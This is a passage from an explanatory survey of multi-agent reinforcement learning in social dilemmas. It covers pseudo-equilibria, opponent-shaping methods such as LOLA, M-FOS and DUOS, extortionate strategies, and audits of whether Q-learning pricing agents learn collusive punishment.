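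In the changing environment, two players can see whether the environment is productive or degraded, but not what the other did. Any defection leaves it degraded in the next round, and mutual cooperation makes it productive again. With benefits of 3 in the productive state and 1.5 in the degraded state, cooperating in both is stable if γ is above 2/3, because defecting lowers the benefit available in the next round. In the ordinary repeated game, unconditional cooperation is never stable, since a player can exploit it without any later loss.

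The group example is a public-goods game in which each member can contribute 1. The contributions are multiplied by 2.8 in a productive environment or 1.2 in a degraded one, then shared equally. In a productive environment, a member of a group of four who withholds a contribution keeps 1 but loses the 0.7 it would have got back, a net gain of 0.3. However, a single defector also creates a one-in-four chance that the environment degrades, and it can recover only if everyone cooperates. The defector's expected loss in the next round is a quarter of the 1.6 difference between the multipliers, or 0.4.

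With five members, the gain is 0.44 and the loss is 0.32γ, so the gain exceeds the loss however patient the agents are. A defector in a larger group gives up a smaller return on its own contribution and has less effect on the environment. In simulations with these multipliers, Geng and colleagues found that agents learned to cooperate in groups of three, but less often in larger groups.

### Real and apparent cooperation

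Learners sometimes cooperate for a long time even though defecting would earn them more. Geng and colleagues show this for two Q-learners with identical starting values and no record of past moves. Always defecting is the only profile that passes their test. But if the starting values are high enough and exploration is rare, the learners settle into a pattern of mostly cooperating:

1. While cooperating has the higher estimate, both players usually cooperate. They rarely defect, but usually earn 4 when they do, so the estimate for defecting slowly rises.
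2. When it passes the estimate for cooperating, both players start defecting and usually earn 1. They now update this estimate in most rounds, so it falls quickly.
3. The estimate for cooperating has hardly changed in the meantime. It is soon the higher one again, and both players go back to cooperating.

Geng and colleagues call this a pseudo-equilibrium. The two estimates stay nearly equal, even though defecting would earn a player exactly 1 more at any moment. Cooperation lasts only because the players update one estimate much more often than the other. As exploration increases, the update rates become more similar, and the pseudo-equilibrium disappears once ε reaches 1 − √(c/b), which is about 0.42 in the running example. Cooperating has the higher estimate about 97% of the time at ε = 0.1 and about 67% of the time at ε = 0.4.

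Waltman and Kaymak had already shown in 2006 that agents without memory could settle on cooperation. They were answering the plausible argument that Q-learners can only converge to a Nash equilibrium, because Q-learning finds each agent's best reply to the others once all agents stop changing. The usual guarantee for Q-learning does not cover their agents, which almost never explore and have a learning rate of 1. With this learning rate, each estimate is just the last payoff from that action.

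In their main theorem, the chance that an agent tries the lower-valued action shrinks exponentially with the gap between the two estimates. Mutual defection ends only if both players try cooperating in the same round, when each faces a gap of P − S. Mutual cooperation ends if just one player tries defecting, but that player faces a gap of R − P. The agents therefore settle on cooperation if R − P > 2(P − S), and on defection if the inequality is reversed. In the running example both sides equal 2, so the condition favours neither outcome. Raising the reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 3.5 would favour cooperation, even though defecting would still be dominant in each round.

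Raising exploration is a poor way to tell real cooperation from apparent cooperation, because it can destabilize the real kind first. In the running example, win-stay, lose-shift stops being stable at about 23% exploration, while the pseudo-equilibrium survives up to 42%. A better check is to fix one player's policy and let the other keep learning. An agent with γ = 0.9 still does best by cooperating against a fixed win-stay, lose-shift player, but it learns to defect against a fixed player without memory.

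### How noise helps agents leave defection

Always defecting is stable in all these repeated games, so agents that start near it should stay there if every update matches its expected value. Real updates contain random error because they use a limited number of observations. Geng and colleagues' agents update their estimates using averages over a batch of B interactions. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√B, so it is twice as large with a batch of 16 as with a batch of 64. A run of lucky results can make cooperating look better than defecting for long enough to change both players' behaviour.

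This was tested in a one-shot Stag Hunt with R = 4, S = 0, T = 2 and P = 1, where mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable. Agents that started by defecting switched to cooperation sooner with smaller batches. An agent that tries cooperating against a defector usually earns 0, but it earns 4 if the co-player also explores by cooperating in that round. In a small batch, one such coincidence can raise the average reward for cooperating a lot. Once both players cooperate, a rare defection earns either 2 or 1, so luck makes less difference, and both rewards are well below the 4 from mutual cooperation.

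Noise therefore moves these agents towards cooperation far more often than away from it. When exploration is rare, the rate of leaving defection shrinks roughly like exp(−B / 16α), and the rate of leaving cooperation like exp(−4B / α), where the exponent is 64 times as large. With other payoffs, noise can instead move agents towards defection more often.

When Geng and colleagues placed agents in overlapping groups of three, those that belonged to fewer groups learned to cooperate sooner. Smaller batches may explain this too, since these agents had fewer interactions between updates, which made their estimates noisier. Sparse networks also help cooperation in evolutionary models, but there the reason is that cooperators end up next to one another.

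These results seem to conflict with the finding of Bertrand and colleagues that lower learning rates, which also reduce noise, make cooperation more likely. But their agents start with optimistic values, from which the expected updates already lead to cooperation, so noise can only hinder it. Agents that start where the expected updates lead back to defection need noise to reach cooperation. That cooperation lasts only if there is a stable cooperative policy, and in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma there is none.

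## Agents that take account of how others learn

An independent learner treats its co-player's current policy as fixed, even though the co-player is also learning, partly from what the agent does. If the agent retaliates against defection, defecting brings less reward, and a co-player that learns from its own rewards will learn to defect less often. Opponent shaping means choosing one's behaviour or updates to steer how a co-player learns. A shaping agent can still aim to maximise only its own return, but it accounts for how its actions change the co-player's policy.

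### Anticipating the co-player's next update

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the first well-known method of this kind, LOLA. Suppose two agents have policy parameters θ₁ and θ₂ and expected returns U₁ and U₂. An independent learner changes θ₁ to raise U₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent tries to raise U₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its return after the co-player's next learning step. It assumes that the co-player is an independent learner with step size η, so that Δθ₂ = η·∇₂U₂, where ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ₂. For small steps this gives the update

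θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ·∇₁U₁ + δη·(∇₂U₁)ᵀ·∇₁∇₂U₂

where δ is the agent's own step size. The parts do different jobs:

- ∇₁U₁ is the ordinary gradient, which an independent learner would follow on its own.
- ∇₂U₁ measures how much the agent would gain if the co-player's policy changed.
- ∇₁∇₂U₂ measures how a change in the agent's policy would alter the direction in which the co-player learns.

The extra term multiplies the last two, and so favours policies that teach the co-player to do what benefits the agent.

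In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA's extra term is zero. Whatever the agent does, raising the co-player's probability of cooperating lowers the co-player's expected reward at the same rate (a slope of −1). The agent therefore cannot change what the co-player learns, and a LOLA agent learns to defect like any other agent.

Repetition changes this. Suppose the agent starts by defecting, then cooperates with probability k after the co-player has cooperated and never after it has defected. The co-player cooperates with a fixed probability q. With γ = 0.9, their average discounted rewards per round are

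- agent: 1 − 0.9kq + 3q
- co-player: 1 − q + 2.7kq

At k = 0.2 and q = 0.5, the ordinary gradient for k is −0.45, because returning favours reduces the agent's reward. The agent would gain 2.82 per unit of q, and each unit of k raises the co-player's slope by 2.7, so with η = 0.1 the extra term is 0.1 × 2.82 × 2.7 = 0.76. The total is +0.31, so the agent reciprocates more. Once k passes 0.37, the co-player's slope turns positive and the co-player learns to cooperate. If η were below about 0.06, the ordinary gradient would outweigh the extra term and k would fall.

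Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where each player's reward is −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Over 50 training runs with exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round and mostly played tit-for-tat, while pairs of independent learners averaged −1.98. LOLA also led to cooperation in the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a small grid. A player gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Independent learners took coins of either colour, whereas about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour. That share fell to about 60% when LOLA agents had to infer the co-player's policy from its moves.

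That drop points to LOLA's assumption that the agent can read the co-player's parameters. The agent also needs to know the co-player's rewards, it looks only one learning step ahead, and its estimates of second derivatives from play are noisy. LOLA also assumes that the co-player is an independent learner, which is false whenever two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in turn. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) found an extreme case in a game of Chicken where a crash gives each driver a reward of −100. Each LOLA agent drove straight on to teach the other to swerve, and they averaged about −86.

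### Extortion

In the earlier example, an agent cooperates with probability k after its co-player cooperates. Once the co-player always cooperates, the agent gains nothing by raising k further. It gains by lowering k, as long as the co-player still does better by cooperating.

Extortion in this sense comes from a 2012 result by William Press and Freeman Dyson, who showed that a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can fix a linear relationship between the two players' long-run average payoffs, whatever the co-player does. Policies that do this are called zero-determinant strategies, after a step in the proof. An extortionate one makes the player's gain over mutual defection a constant multiple of the co-player's gain.

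In the running example, k = 0.6 gives a multiple of three. Suppose the co-player cooperates in a fraction f of all rounds, in any pattern. The extortioner then cooperates in a fraction 0.6f. Each cooperative move costs the player who makes it 1 and gives the other 3, so over many rounds:

- the extortioner averages 1 + 3f − 0.6f = 1 + 2.4f
- the co-player averages 1 + 1.8f − f = 1 + 0.8f

The co-player cannot change the ratio of 2.4 to 0.8 by remembering more or by timing its defections cleverly. It can only choose f, and its payoff is highest at f = 1. Other values of k give harsher or milder terms. The table shows the long-run averages when the co-player always cooperates:

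| k | Extortioner | Co-player | Ratio of gains over mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 (tit-for-tat)** | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **0.8** | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| **0.6** | 3.4 | 1.8 | 3 |
| **0.4** | 3.6 | 1.2 | 13 |

Below k = 1/3, the co-player does better to defect. Its reward for cooperating comes a round later, so with discounting, cooperating at k = 0.6 is its best reply only if the discount factor γ is above about 0.56.

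Extortion depends on the co-player cooperating. If the co-player refuses to cooperate at all, it loses 0.8 per round and the extortioner loses 2.4. Lu and colleagues point out that a co-player that knew the extortioner could change its policy might therefore refuse to cooperate until it gets better terms. An independent learner never does this, because it treats the extortioner's policy as fixed and follows its own gradient to full cooperation. Two extortioners do badly against each other. If each cooperates only 0.6 times as often as the other, both frequencies must be zero, and both players earn 1.

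### Shaping over many episodes

Lu and colleagues' method, M-FOS (model-free opponent shaping), replaced LOLA's one-step forecast with trial and error. It treats the whole learning process as a larger game in which each step is one episode of the original game. The agent's action is the policy it will use in the next episode, and its reward is the return from that episode. The co-player updates its policy between episodes. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can learn which sequences of policies earn high returns over 100 episodes, without second derivatives or a model of how the co-player learns.

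M-FOS averaged −0.51 per round against an independent learner in the same prisoner's dilemma that Foerster and colleagues used, while the learner averaged −2.14. That is worse for the learner than the −2 from mutual defection. No fixed extortionate policy could have done this, since a player can always secure −2 by defecting. M-FOS did it by changing its policy faster than the learner could adapt. It played tit-for-tat until the learner had learned to cooperate, then alternated between extortion and defection. When the co-player instead worked out its best reply to each new policy in advance, M-FOS settled on a policy close to Press and Dyson's extortion.

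Lu and colleagues also report that M-FOS exploited LOLA, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09. They trained M-FOS with both a genetic algorithm and a policy-gradient method and listed the better result for each pairing, which here came from the genetic algorithm. With the policy-gradient method, both players scored about −1.03, close to mutual cooperation. The result therefore shows that LOLA can be exploited, but not that M-FOS reliably learns to exploit it.

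How M-FOS treats other agents depends on which agents it trains with. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) notes that it commonly exploits independent learners after training against them, while two M-FOS agents that train together learn to reciprocate. Lu and colleagues trained such pairs by starting with independent learners and gradually replacing them with other M-FOS agents. The final pairs had an average reward of −1.01 and mostly played tit-for-tat.

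In these small games, M-FOS still took the co-player's current policy as input. SHAPER, introduced in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), removed that requirement by using a single recurrent network that both plays the game and shapes the co-player's learning, relying on its memory of earlier episodes.

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, took a different route and simplified the update itself. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's average behaviour in the same state. An ordinary policy-gradient learner makes an action more likely if its own advantage A₁ is positive. Advantage Alignment adds a term that includes the co-player's advantage A₂:

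A₁(t) + β · [ γ·A₁(t−1) + γ²·A₁(t−2) + … ] · A₂(t)

The bracket summarises how well the agent has done recently, and β sets the weight of the new term. Suppose that cooperating now has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and 1.5 for the co-player, and β = 0.5. If the bracket is 2, the total is −0.5 + 0.5 × 2 × 1.5 = +1, and the agent becomes more likely to cooperate. If the bracket is −2, the total is −2, and the agent becomes less likely to cooperate. The update is thus a form of reciprocity. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), which applies the method to language models, explains that after a bad run the new term works against the co-player's interests.

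Duque and colleagues proved that earlier shaping methods implicitly do the same thing. Their method needs no second derivatives and can handle continuous actions, but it still has to estimate the co-player's advantages. In the 2026 study of the InvestESG climate simulation, Duque and colleagues report that, with a common way of estimating advantages, the method starts with a strong bias towards cooperation, which accounts for part of its success. In their modified simulation, companies trained with the method shared the cost of climate protection and spent only when the risk rose, while ordinary learners spent too much and did not coordinate.

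### How mutual extortion can turn into cooperation

If the best way to treat an independent learner is to extort it, why should two shaping agents ever cooperate? Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, answered this by studying the repeated prisoner's dilemma with exact gradients. Their "learning-aware" agents observe a co-player over many episodes and maximise their return over all of them. The explanation has three steps:

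1. **Shaping agents learn to extort independent learners.** They do so even if they start out always defecting, because they can observe that a less hostile policy makes the co-player more cooperative later.
2. **Mutual extortion turns into cooperation.** Meulemans and colleagues took agents that had learned to extort and let them train against each other. Each now faced a co-player that rewarded cooperation, if ungenerously, and both became more cooperative.
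3. **The population has to be mixed.** Agents that trained with both independent learners and other shaping agents learned to cooperate with the latter. Groups made up only of shaping agents stayed in mutual defection.

The running example shows why the second step is plausible. Against a co-player with k = 0.6, one more cooperative move lowers an agent's payoff by 1 but raises it by an average of 1.8 in the next round. Two agents that occasionally cooperate unprompted will both learn this and cooperate more often. If neither ever cooperates first, they have nothing to learn from, as happens with two strict extortioners.

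A shaping agent can watch independent learners update between episodes, so it can learn that its behaviour changes theirs. In a group of only shaping agents, none updates quickly enough for the others to see. Each agent faces a co-player that seems fixed during the period it can observe but changes for unseen reasons, as in ordinary independent learning. In a mixed population, the independent learners make extortion more rewarding than defection, and the shaping agents make cooperation more rewarding than extortion. Meulemans and colleagues found that always defecting is no longer a Nash equilibrium in such a population.

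This also explains LOLA's success. A LOLA agent models the other agent as an independent learner that starts from the other agent's actual policy. If it looks only a few steps ahead, the modeled learner still resembles another shaping agent, and both parts of the mechanism operate at once. If it looks many steps ahead, the resemblance fades and only the incentive to extort remains. Meulemans and colleagues confirmed that looking further ahead lowered the rewards of two LOLA agents. A new independent learner placed against one of the resulting policies accepted unfair cooperation, so the low rewards had come from two agents trying to extort each other. Results improved when the update also included the ordinary gradient against the other agent's current policy.

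To apply the idea with neural networks, they derived a new learning rule, COALA-PG. An independent learner usually updates on a batch of games played in parallel. In a batch of 100 games, one action has only about a hundredth of the whole batch's effect on the learner's update, but that update then affects all 100 games in the next episode. COALA-PG correctly weighs the current episode against later ones. The M-FOS rule gives the current episode too much weight, and agents trained with it in this setting ended up in mutual defection. Lu and colleagues had avoided the problem by using exact returns and simple policies.

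COALA-PG agents extorted independent learners and cooperated with one another, without being told which kind they faced. They did the same in a small two-player version of Clean Up, where they got independent learners to do more of the cleaning and attack less. In that game, the independent learners also earned more reward than they did against agents trained by the older methods.

### Cooperation from a varied set of co-players

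These experiments still separate fast learners from slow ones. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues removed this separation in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026). Their agents use recurrent networks that take the whole history of a game as input, so an agent can work out what kind of co-player it has and adjust during the game without changing its weights. This in-context learning can replace the independent learner's updates, so the same agent learns quickly within a game and slowly across games.

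In training, each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a simple fixed policy. Each fixed policy had five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible joint moves in the previous round. The agents received no information about who their co-player was. Every game lasted 100 rounds. In each round, both players got 1 if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator got −1.

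Weis and colleagues tried two learning methods. One was a standard actor-critic algorithm in which each agent maximises its own return. The other, predictive policy improvement, trains a network to predict the rest of the game, simulates 15 rounds ahead and favours actions with better simulated results. Agents trained with either method learned to cooperate with each other in ten runs with different random seeds.

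Two changes to the set-up each led to mutual defection:

- In one version, the agents were told at the start of the game who they faced. They received the exact probabilities of a fixed policy, or a signal that the co-player was another learner.
- In the other, agents trained only against another learning agent. For the predictive method, the researchers also replaced the early training data with games of random moves.

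The agents then did not need to infer their co-player's policy from its moves. An agent that knows it is facing another learner can keep a separate policy for that case, and if that policy does not respond to the co-player, the co-player cannot shape it. Cooperation here seems to depend on the agents' uncertainty about one another, so it could be fragile among agents that can recognise each other's type.

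In further experiments, Weis and colleagues reproduced the mechanism one stage at a time. They first trained an agent only against fixed policies, and it learned to find a good reply within a single game. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it, which learned to extort it. Finally, they paired two extortioners, which became more cooperative both within each game and over training. With the actor-critic method, this last stage was unstable, and some of the five runs eventually returned to mutual defection.

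The 100-round limit matters in theory because backward induction rules out cooperation if both players know which round is last. Weis and colleagues chose that length because their small networks behave much as they would in an endless game. Agents that can count rounds and reason backwards might behave differently.

### A learned update rule

The methods described so far rely on a researcher's formula or on a network whose learning algorithm is hidden in its weights. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses machine learning to find the update rule. Its method, DUOS, has two networks. One holds the agent's policy. After each 20-round match, the other takes as input the moves, the agent's rewards and the agent's payoff table, and outputs how much to raise or lower the agent's chance of cooperating in each of five situations: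 the first round and the four possible previous joint moves. It has no access to the co-player's policy, rewards or learning rule.

Lee and colleagues train the rule over many "lifetimes" of 100 matches. Each lifetime starts from a random policy, and training adjusts the rule so that the policies it produces earn more. In the first stage, 40% of the training weight went to lifetimes against a copy of the agent, 40% to lifetimes against independent learners, and 10% each to lifetimes against co-players that nearly always cooperate and co-players that nearly always defect. They then trained six successive opponents to exploit the rule and retrained the rule against them.

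The rule does shape independent learners. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the independent learner cooperated in 93% of rounds by the end of 50 matches, while DUOS cooperated in only 16%. To check that shaping was the cause, Lee and colleagues replayed the lifetimes with DUOS using its final policy from the start. The independent learner then cooperated in only 14% of rounds by the end, so its earlier cooperation had come from the sequence of DUOS's policies rather than the last one.

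In a tournament with eight other methods, DUOS had the highest average score in the prisoner's dilemma, at 2.18 per round, although it earned less than its co-player in six of its eight pairings. This was possible because the score measures a method's own points, so losing narrowly when both players score highly is better than winning narrowly when both score poorly. DUOS also came first overall across five games, but this is less impressive because only four methods entered all five. It finished fifth of seven in Stag Hunt and third of five in the Coin Game, where its learned rule was almost identical to REINFORCE, with no shaping.

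Before the tournament, Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce the published results of their rivals, mostly with pass marks set in advance. The supplementary tables give a mixed picture:

| Method | Result they checked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **LOLA** | Cooperation between two LOLA agents | Reproduced (−1.04, published −1.06) |
| **M-FOS** | Exploitation of an independent learner | Reproduced in both runs |
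| **M-FOS** | Cooperation between M-FOS agents in the Coin Game | Failed (1 of 3 runs passed) |
| **SHAPER** | Reward in the prisoner's dilemma | Just short of the target (2.97, target 3.15) |
| **COALA-PG** | Shaping of independent learners | Reproduced |
| **COALA-PG** | Cooperation in a mixed population | Failed |
| **Advantage Alignment** | Cooperative policy in the prisoner's dilemma | Failed (0 of 6 runs) |

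LOQA, which shapes its co-player's behavior using estimates of the co-player's action values, passed in one of three runs with the settings in its paper and in none with the settings in its released code. Reciprocator, which rewards an agent for its influence on the co-player's returns, failed in all eight runs with its published formula but passed in all eight with its released code.

These failures do not refute the original results. Lee and colleagues had to rebuild COALA-PG and the prisoner's dilemma experiment for Advantage Alignment because neither has public code, and they could have missed a detail. But the failed COALA-PG check concerns the third step of Meulemans and colleagues' explanation, which produces cooperation. The check did not test the exact-gradient version of that step, and Weis and colleagues found a similar effect with different algorithms. However, the Meulemans and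 Weis teams shared several researchers, so a successful replication by an unconnected group would strengthen the evidence considerably.

### Whose return the training counts

Two DUOS agents cooperated in 93% of rounds over a lifetime and in nearly all rounds by the end. But whenever the rule played a copy of itself in training, both copies received the average of their two returns, so this is not a case of self-interested agents discovering cooperation.

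If one copy defects in a single round while the other cooperates, its own payoff rises from 3 to 5 and the other's falls from 3 to 0. Their average payoff falls from 3 to 2.5, so an objective based on the average discourages defection, whereas one based on the copy's own return would favour it. Lee and colleagues, discussing a variant trained only against copies, call the average-based objective "a common-interest objective".

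Maximising the average of the two copies' returns is defensible if the designer wants the rule to do well against itself, because the copies share one rule and the game is symmetric, so the average equals the return that either copy can expect. As with a single policy training against itself, pure self-interest favours cooperation if both copies change together. But that reasoning covers only agents that are certain to share a rule. DUOS's exploitation of independent learners is a result about self-interest, because it was trained there only on its own return, while its cooperation with copies shows what a rule learns when the designer has already merged the two players' interests.

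M-FOS is a cleaner test because its two agents have separate parameters and each maximises its own reward. When Lee and colleagues ran its training schedule in the prisoner's dilemma, the pairs averaged 2.99 out of a possible 3. Self-interested shaping agents can therefore learn to cooperate in this game without a shared reward, at least if their training begins with independent learners.

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) introduced reciprocal Q-augmentation in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*. The agent observes only its own rewards and learns to predict how the co-player will respond to each of its actions. It then estimates the co-player's return by evaluating its own Q-function with the two players' actions swapped. The agent's policy is cooperative if it adds this estimate to its own value and hostile if it subtracts it.

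In a single round of the running example, suppose the agent expects the co-player to cooperate and gives its own value and the co-player's equal weight. The cooperative policy adds the two values, so cooperating scores 3 + 3 = 6, defecting scores 4 + 0 = 4, and the agent cooperates. The hostile policy subtracts the co-player's value from the agent's, so cooperating scores 3 − 3 = 0, defecting scores 4 − 0 = 4, and the agent defects. The agent switches between the two policies according to a running measure of how cooperative the co-player has been.

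Morri and colleagues report that one such agent, while still learning itself, can teach cooperation to ordinary learners that would otherwise end up defecting. The method does not model the co-player's updates, and it requires the two players to have the same actions and similarly ordered payoffs. The agent learns only from its own reward, and the players do not transfer rewards to each other. However, its cooperative policy maximises an estimate of their combined return, so the agent does not act only to increase its own reward.

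### What happens to weaker learners

Researchers often present opponent shaping as a way for self-interested agents to escape mutual defection. For two agents that can both shape, it sometimes is. If only one can, the outcome depends on how well it shapes. The table puts results from different prisoner's dilemmas on one scale, where 0 is the payoff for mutual defection and 1 the payoff for mutual cooperation:

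| Shaping agent | Its own payoff | Independent learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **LOLA** | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| **Fixed extortion with k = 0.6** | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| **DUOS** | 1.48 | −0.05 |
| **M-FOS** | 1.49 | −0.14 |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because LOLA's comes from the end of training, the extortion figure is calculated, and the other two are averages over a whole learning process. Still, the independent learner gained from playing against LOLA, which looks one step ahead, but against the two methods that plan over many episodes it did slightly worse than under mutual defection. A fixed extortioner has to leave its victim some reason to cooperate, but an agent that keeps changing its policy does not, as long as its victim learns slowly enough.

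The weaker agent therefore has good reason to become a shaper too. In Foerster and colleagues' experiment, an independent learner facing LOLA would have raised its average reward from −1.54 to −1.04 by switching to LOLA itself. But only agents with enough information and computing power can do this, and shaping does not guarantee a good outcome. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, M-FOS and SHAPER earned 1.42 and 1.35 per round against each other in the prisoner's dilemma, far below the 3 each would have earned from mutual cooperation. Both had trained only against independent learners, so they had learned to extort but had never faced a co-player that resisted extortion.

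The problem was worse in the tournament's version of Chicken, where each driver gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. M-FOS and SHAPER averaged 0.06 and 0.26 against each other because they nearly always crashed. DUOS, using the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma, also did not swerve against M-FOS and earned 0.11. A version of DUOS trained on Chicken learned to swerve, which raised its payoff against M-FOS to 0.98 and gave M-FOS about 3.87. Swerving was the better reply for a self-interested agent, but it also rewarded M-FOS for refusing to swerve, and M-FOS's average score in the tournament rose from 1.60 to 2.31.

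## When cooperation between learning agents is collusion

A payoff table lists only what the players earn, so it can leave out harm to everyone else. Sellers collude when they cooperate at buyers' expense. For example, if two sellers both keep their prices high, each earns more because their customers pay more.

Many experiments on learning sellers use the market that Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) set out in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make, and each customer buys one of them or nothing. If each seller maximises its profit in a single period, both charge about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.93. If these were the only two prices, the sellers' profits per potential customer would be:

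| | Rival charges 1.93 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge 1.93** | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.12, 0.37 |
| **Charge 1.47** | 0.37, 0.12 | 0.22, 0.22 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which charging a high price counts as cooperating, and both sellers earn about 50% more if neither undercuts the other. The table does not include the customers. When both prices are high, the share of customers who buy anything falls from 94% to 73%, and those who still buy pay about 31% more.

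Economists usually mean more by collusion than high prices. Calvano and colleagues require a reward-punishment scheme, in which sellers keep prices high because a seller who undercut the others would lead them to lower their prices too, and would end up worse off. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) uses a broader definition, which covers any prices above the competitive level that learning algorithms reach without being designed to.

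The mechanism matters in law because competition policy typically targets agreements between firms. A high price alone is not an agreement, and it may simply result from a poor estimate of demand. Two firms that each punish the other for undercutting come much closer to an agreement, even if they have never communicated. Calvano and colleagues describe the usual approach to such tacit collusion as fairly lenient, partly because people seem to find tacit collusion extremely hard to achieve. Evidence that ordinary pricing software learns to retaliate would be a reason to reconsider that approach.

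### Learning to punish a price cut

Calvano and colleagues gave two independent Q-learners 15 evenly spaced prices to choose from, between 1.43 and 1.97. Each agent's state was the pair of prices from the last period, so its table had 225 states and 3,375 entries. The agents used γ = 0.95, began by choosing at random and explored less and less. A session ended when neither agent's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods, which took about 850,000 periods at typical settings. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and measured the results with a profit index:

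(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit index averaged between 70% and 90% across the settings, and 85% in the main experiment. Some later studies use a similar index for prices, which gives lower numbers for the same behaviour because profit changes little near the monopoly price. If both sellers charge 1.775, for example, the price index is 67% and the profit index is about 87%.

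To find out why neither agent undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues waited until prices had settled, then forced one agent to charge the price that would earn it the most in a single period. After that period, the agent followed its learned policy again. The rival responded by cutting its own price, and in most cases both agents returned to their old prices after five to seven periods. The forced cut made the agent worse off in more than 95% of cases and lowered its discounted profit by 3–4% on average. The pattern resembles win-stay, lose-shift, which Bertrand and colleagues proved Q-learners can reach in the prisoner's dilemma.

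Other results support the view that this is punishment. Agents without memory, which cannot retaliate, earned only slightly more than the competitive profit, and so did agents with a low γ. After a small forced cut, both agents cut their prices further before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues argue that this overshooting makes sense as punishment but would be hard to explain if prices were drifting back to their earlier level.

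### An audit of the punishment

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the same market, then tested the fixed policies with learning and exploration switched off. The pairs had an average price index of 0.67. The forced price cut led to the familiar response, with the rival's price falling in 1,013 pairs and prices returning to their earlier pattern in 1,006. The cut was unprofitable in 946 pairs (92%).

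Next, they forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level. This benefits the rival, yet in 960 pairs the rival cut its own price, typically from about 1.78 to 1.51, and prices then returned as before. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge that a rule that punishes every departure from the usual prices would produce the same response. The response therefore does not depend on whether the rival was harmed, but it could still be punishment.

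Part of the explanation is that most pairs would have ended up at the same prices from any starting point. When both policies are fixed, the current prices determine the next ones, and in 914 pairs all 225 states led to the same final prices or the same cycle. Calvano and colleagues found much the same in 92% of their sessions and saw it as cooperation recovering from disruption, so this fact fits both views. Pairs of tables filled with random numbers also returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, compared with 99% for trained pairs, so a return is weak evidence of a learned strategy.

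Re-pairing the agents gave stronger evidence. If each agent had learned a general rule for keeping prices high, the rule should also work with a new partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched agents from different pairs 2,000 times, and the average price index fell 80%, from 0.67 to 0.13. Agents from pairs that had settled on the same price did just as badly, which suggests that the drop was not caused by agents punishing each other for charging different prices. In an earlier, similar test by Calvano and colleagues, the profit index fell from 85% to about 20%, but their agents were still learning and soon raised their prices again.

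The agents also did badly against an opponent that really does punish, a grim-trigger player that started at a cooperative price. 77% of the agents undercut it within four periods and never cooperated again. Learning was turned off, so they could not adjust when undercutting proved costly, but the test suggests that their policies contained no general rule for avoiding retaliation.

### Two ways to test a deviation

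The forced cut tests a single deviation, in which the agent undercuts once and then returns to its learned policy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the most profitable plan of any length against each partner's fixed policy. On average, the best plan raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5%. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already doing as well as they could, and only one pair consisted of two such agents.

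A small example shows how a single cut can lose money when a longer plan would gain. Suppose high prices earn each seller 3 and low prices earn each 1, while a lone undercutter earns 5.5 and its rival 0. After the agent undercuts it, the rival charges a low price for one period and then a high price again, whatever the agent does. The agent's learned policy is always to charge a high price. With γ = 0.95, its options over two periods are:

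- charge a high price twice: 3 + 0.95 × 3 = 5.85
- undercut once, then return to the learned policy: 5.5 + 0.95 × 0 = 5.5
- undercut, then keep the price low: 5.5 + 0.95 × 1 = 6.45

The agent can earn about 10% more than it does now by repeating the last plan forever, but the one-period test would show deviating to be unprofitable.

This difference may explain why Calvano and colleagues classed about half of their sessions as Nash equilibria, with an average shortfall of only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe that they calculated these figures by changing one action and keeping the rest of the agent's policy. Calvano and colleagues report solving a system of linear equations, which fits that reading, because choosing the best action at every later step would make the equations non-linear. However, they also describe the results as best responses, so the point is not settled. The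 audit trained its agents for less time, but that explains only part of the gap. In five pairs that trained until their policies were stable, as in the original experiment, the best plan still gained 10.4%.

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) found learned punishments with a faster method. Its agents used soft actor-critic, which replaces the table with neural networks, so they could choose any price within a range. They trained for about 50,000 periods. When an agent was then forced to cut its price for one period, the cut was unprofitable in 36% of cases. In those cases, the rival responded by lowering its own price and then gradually raising it again.

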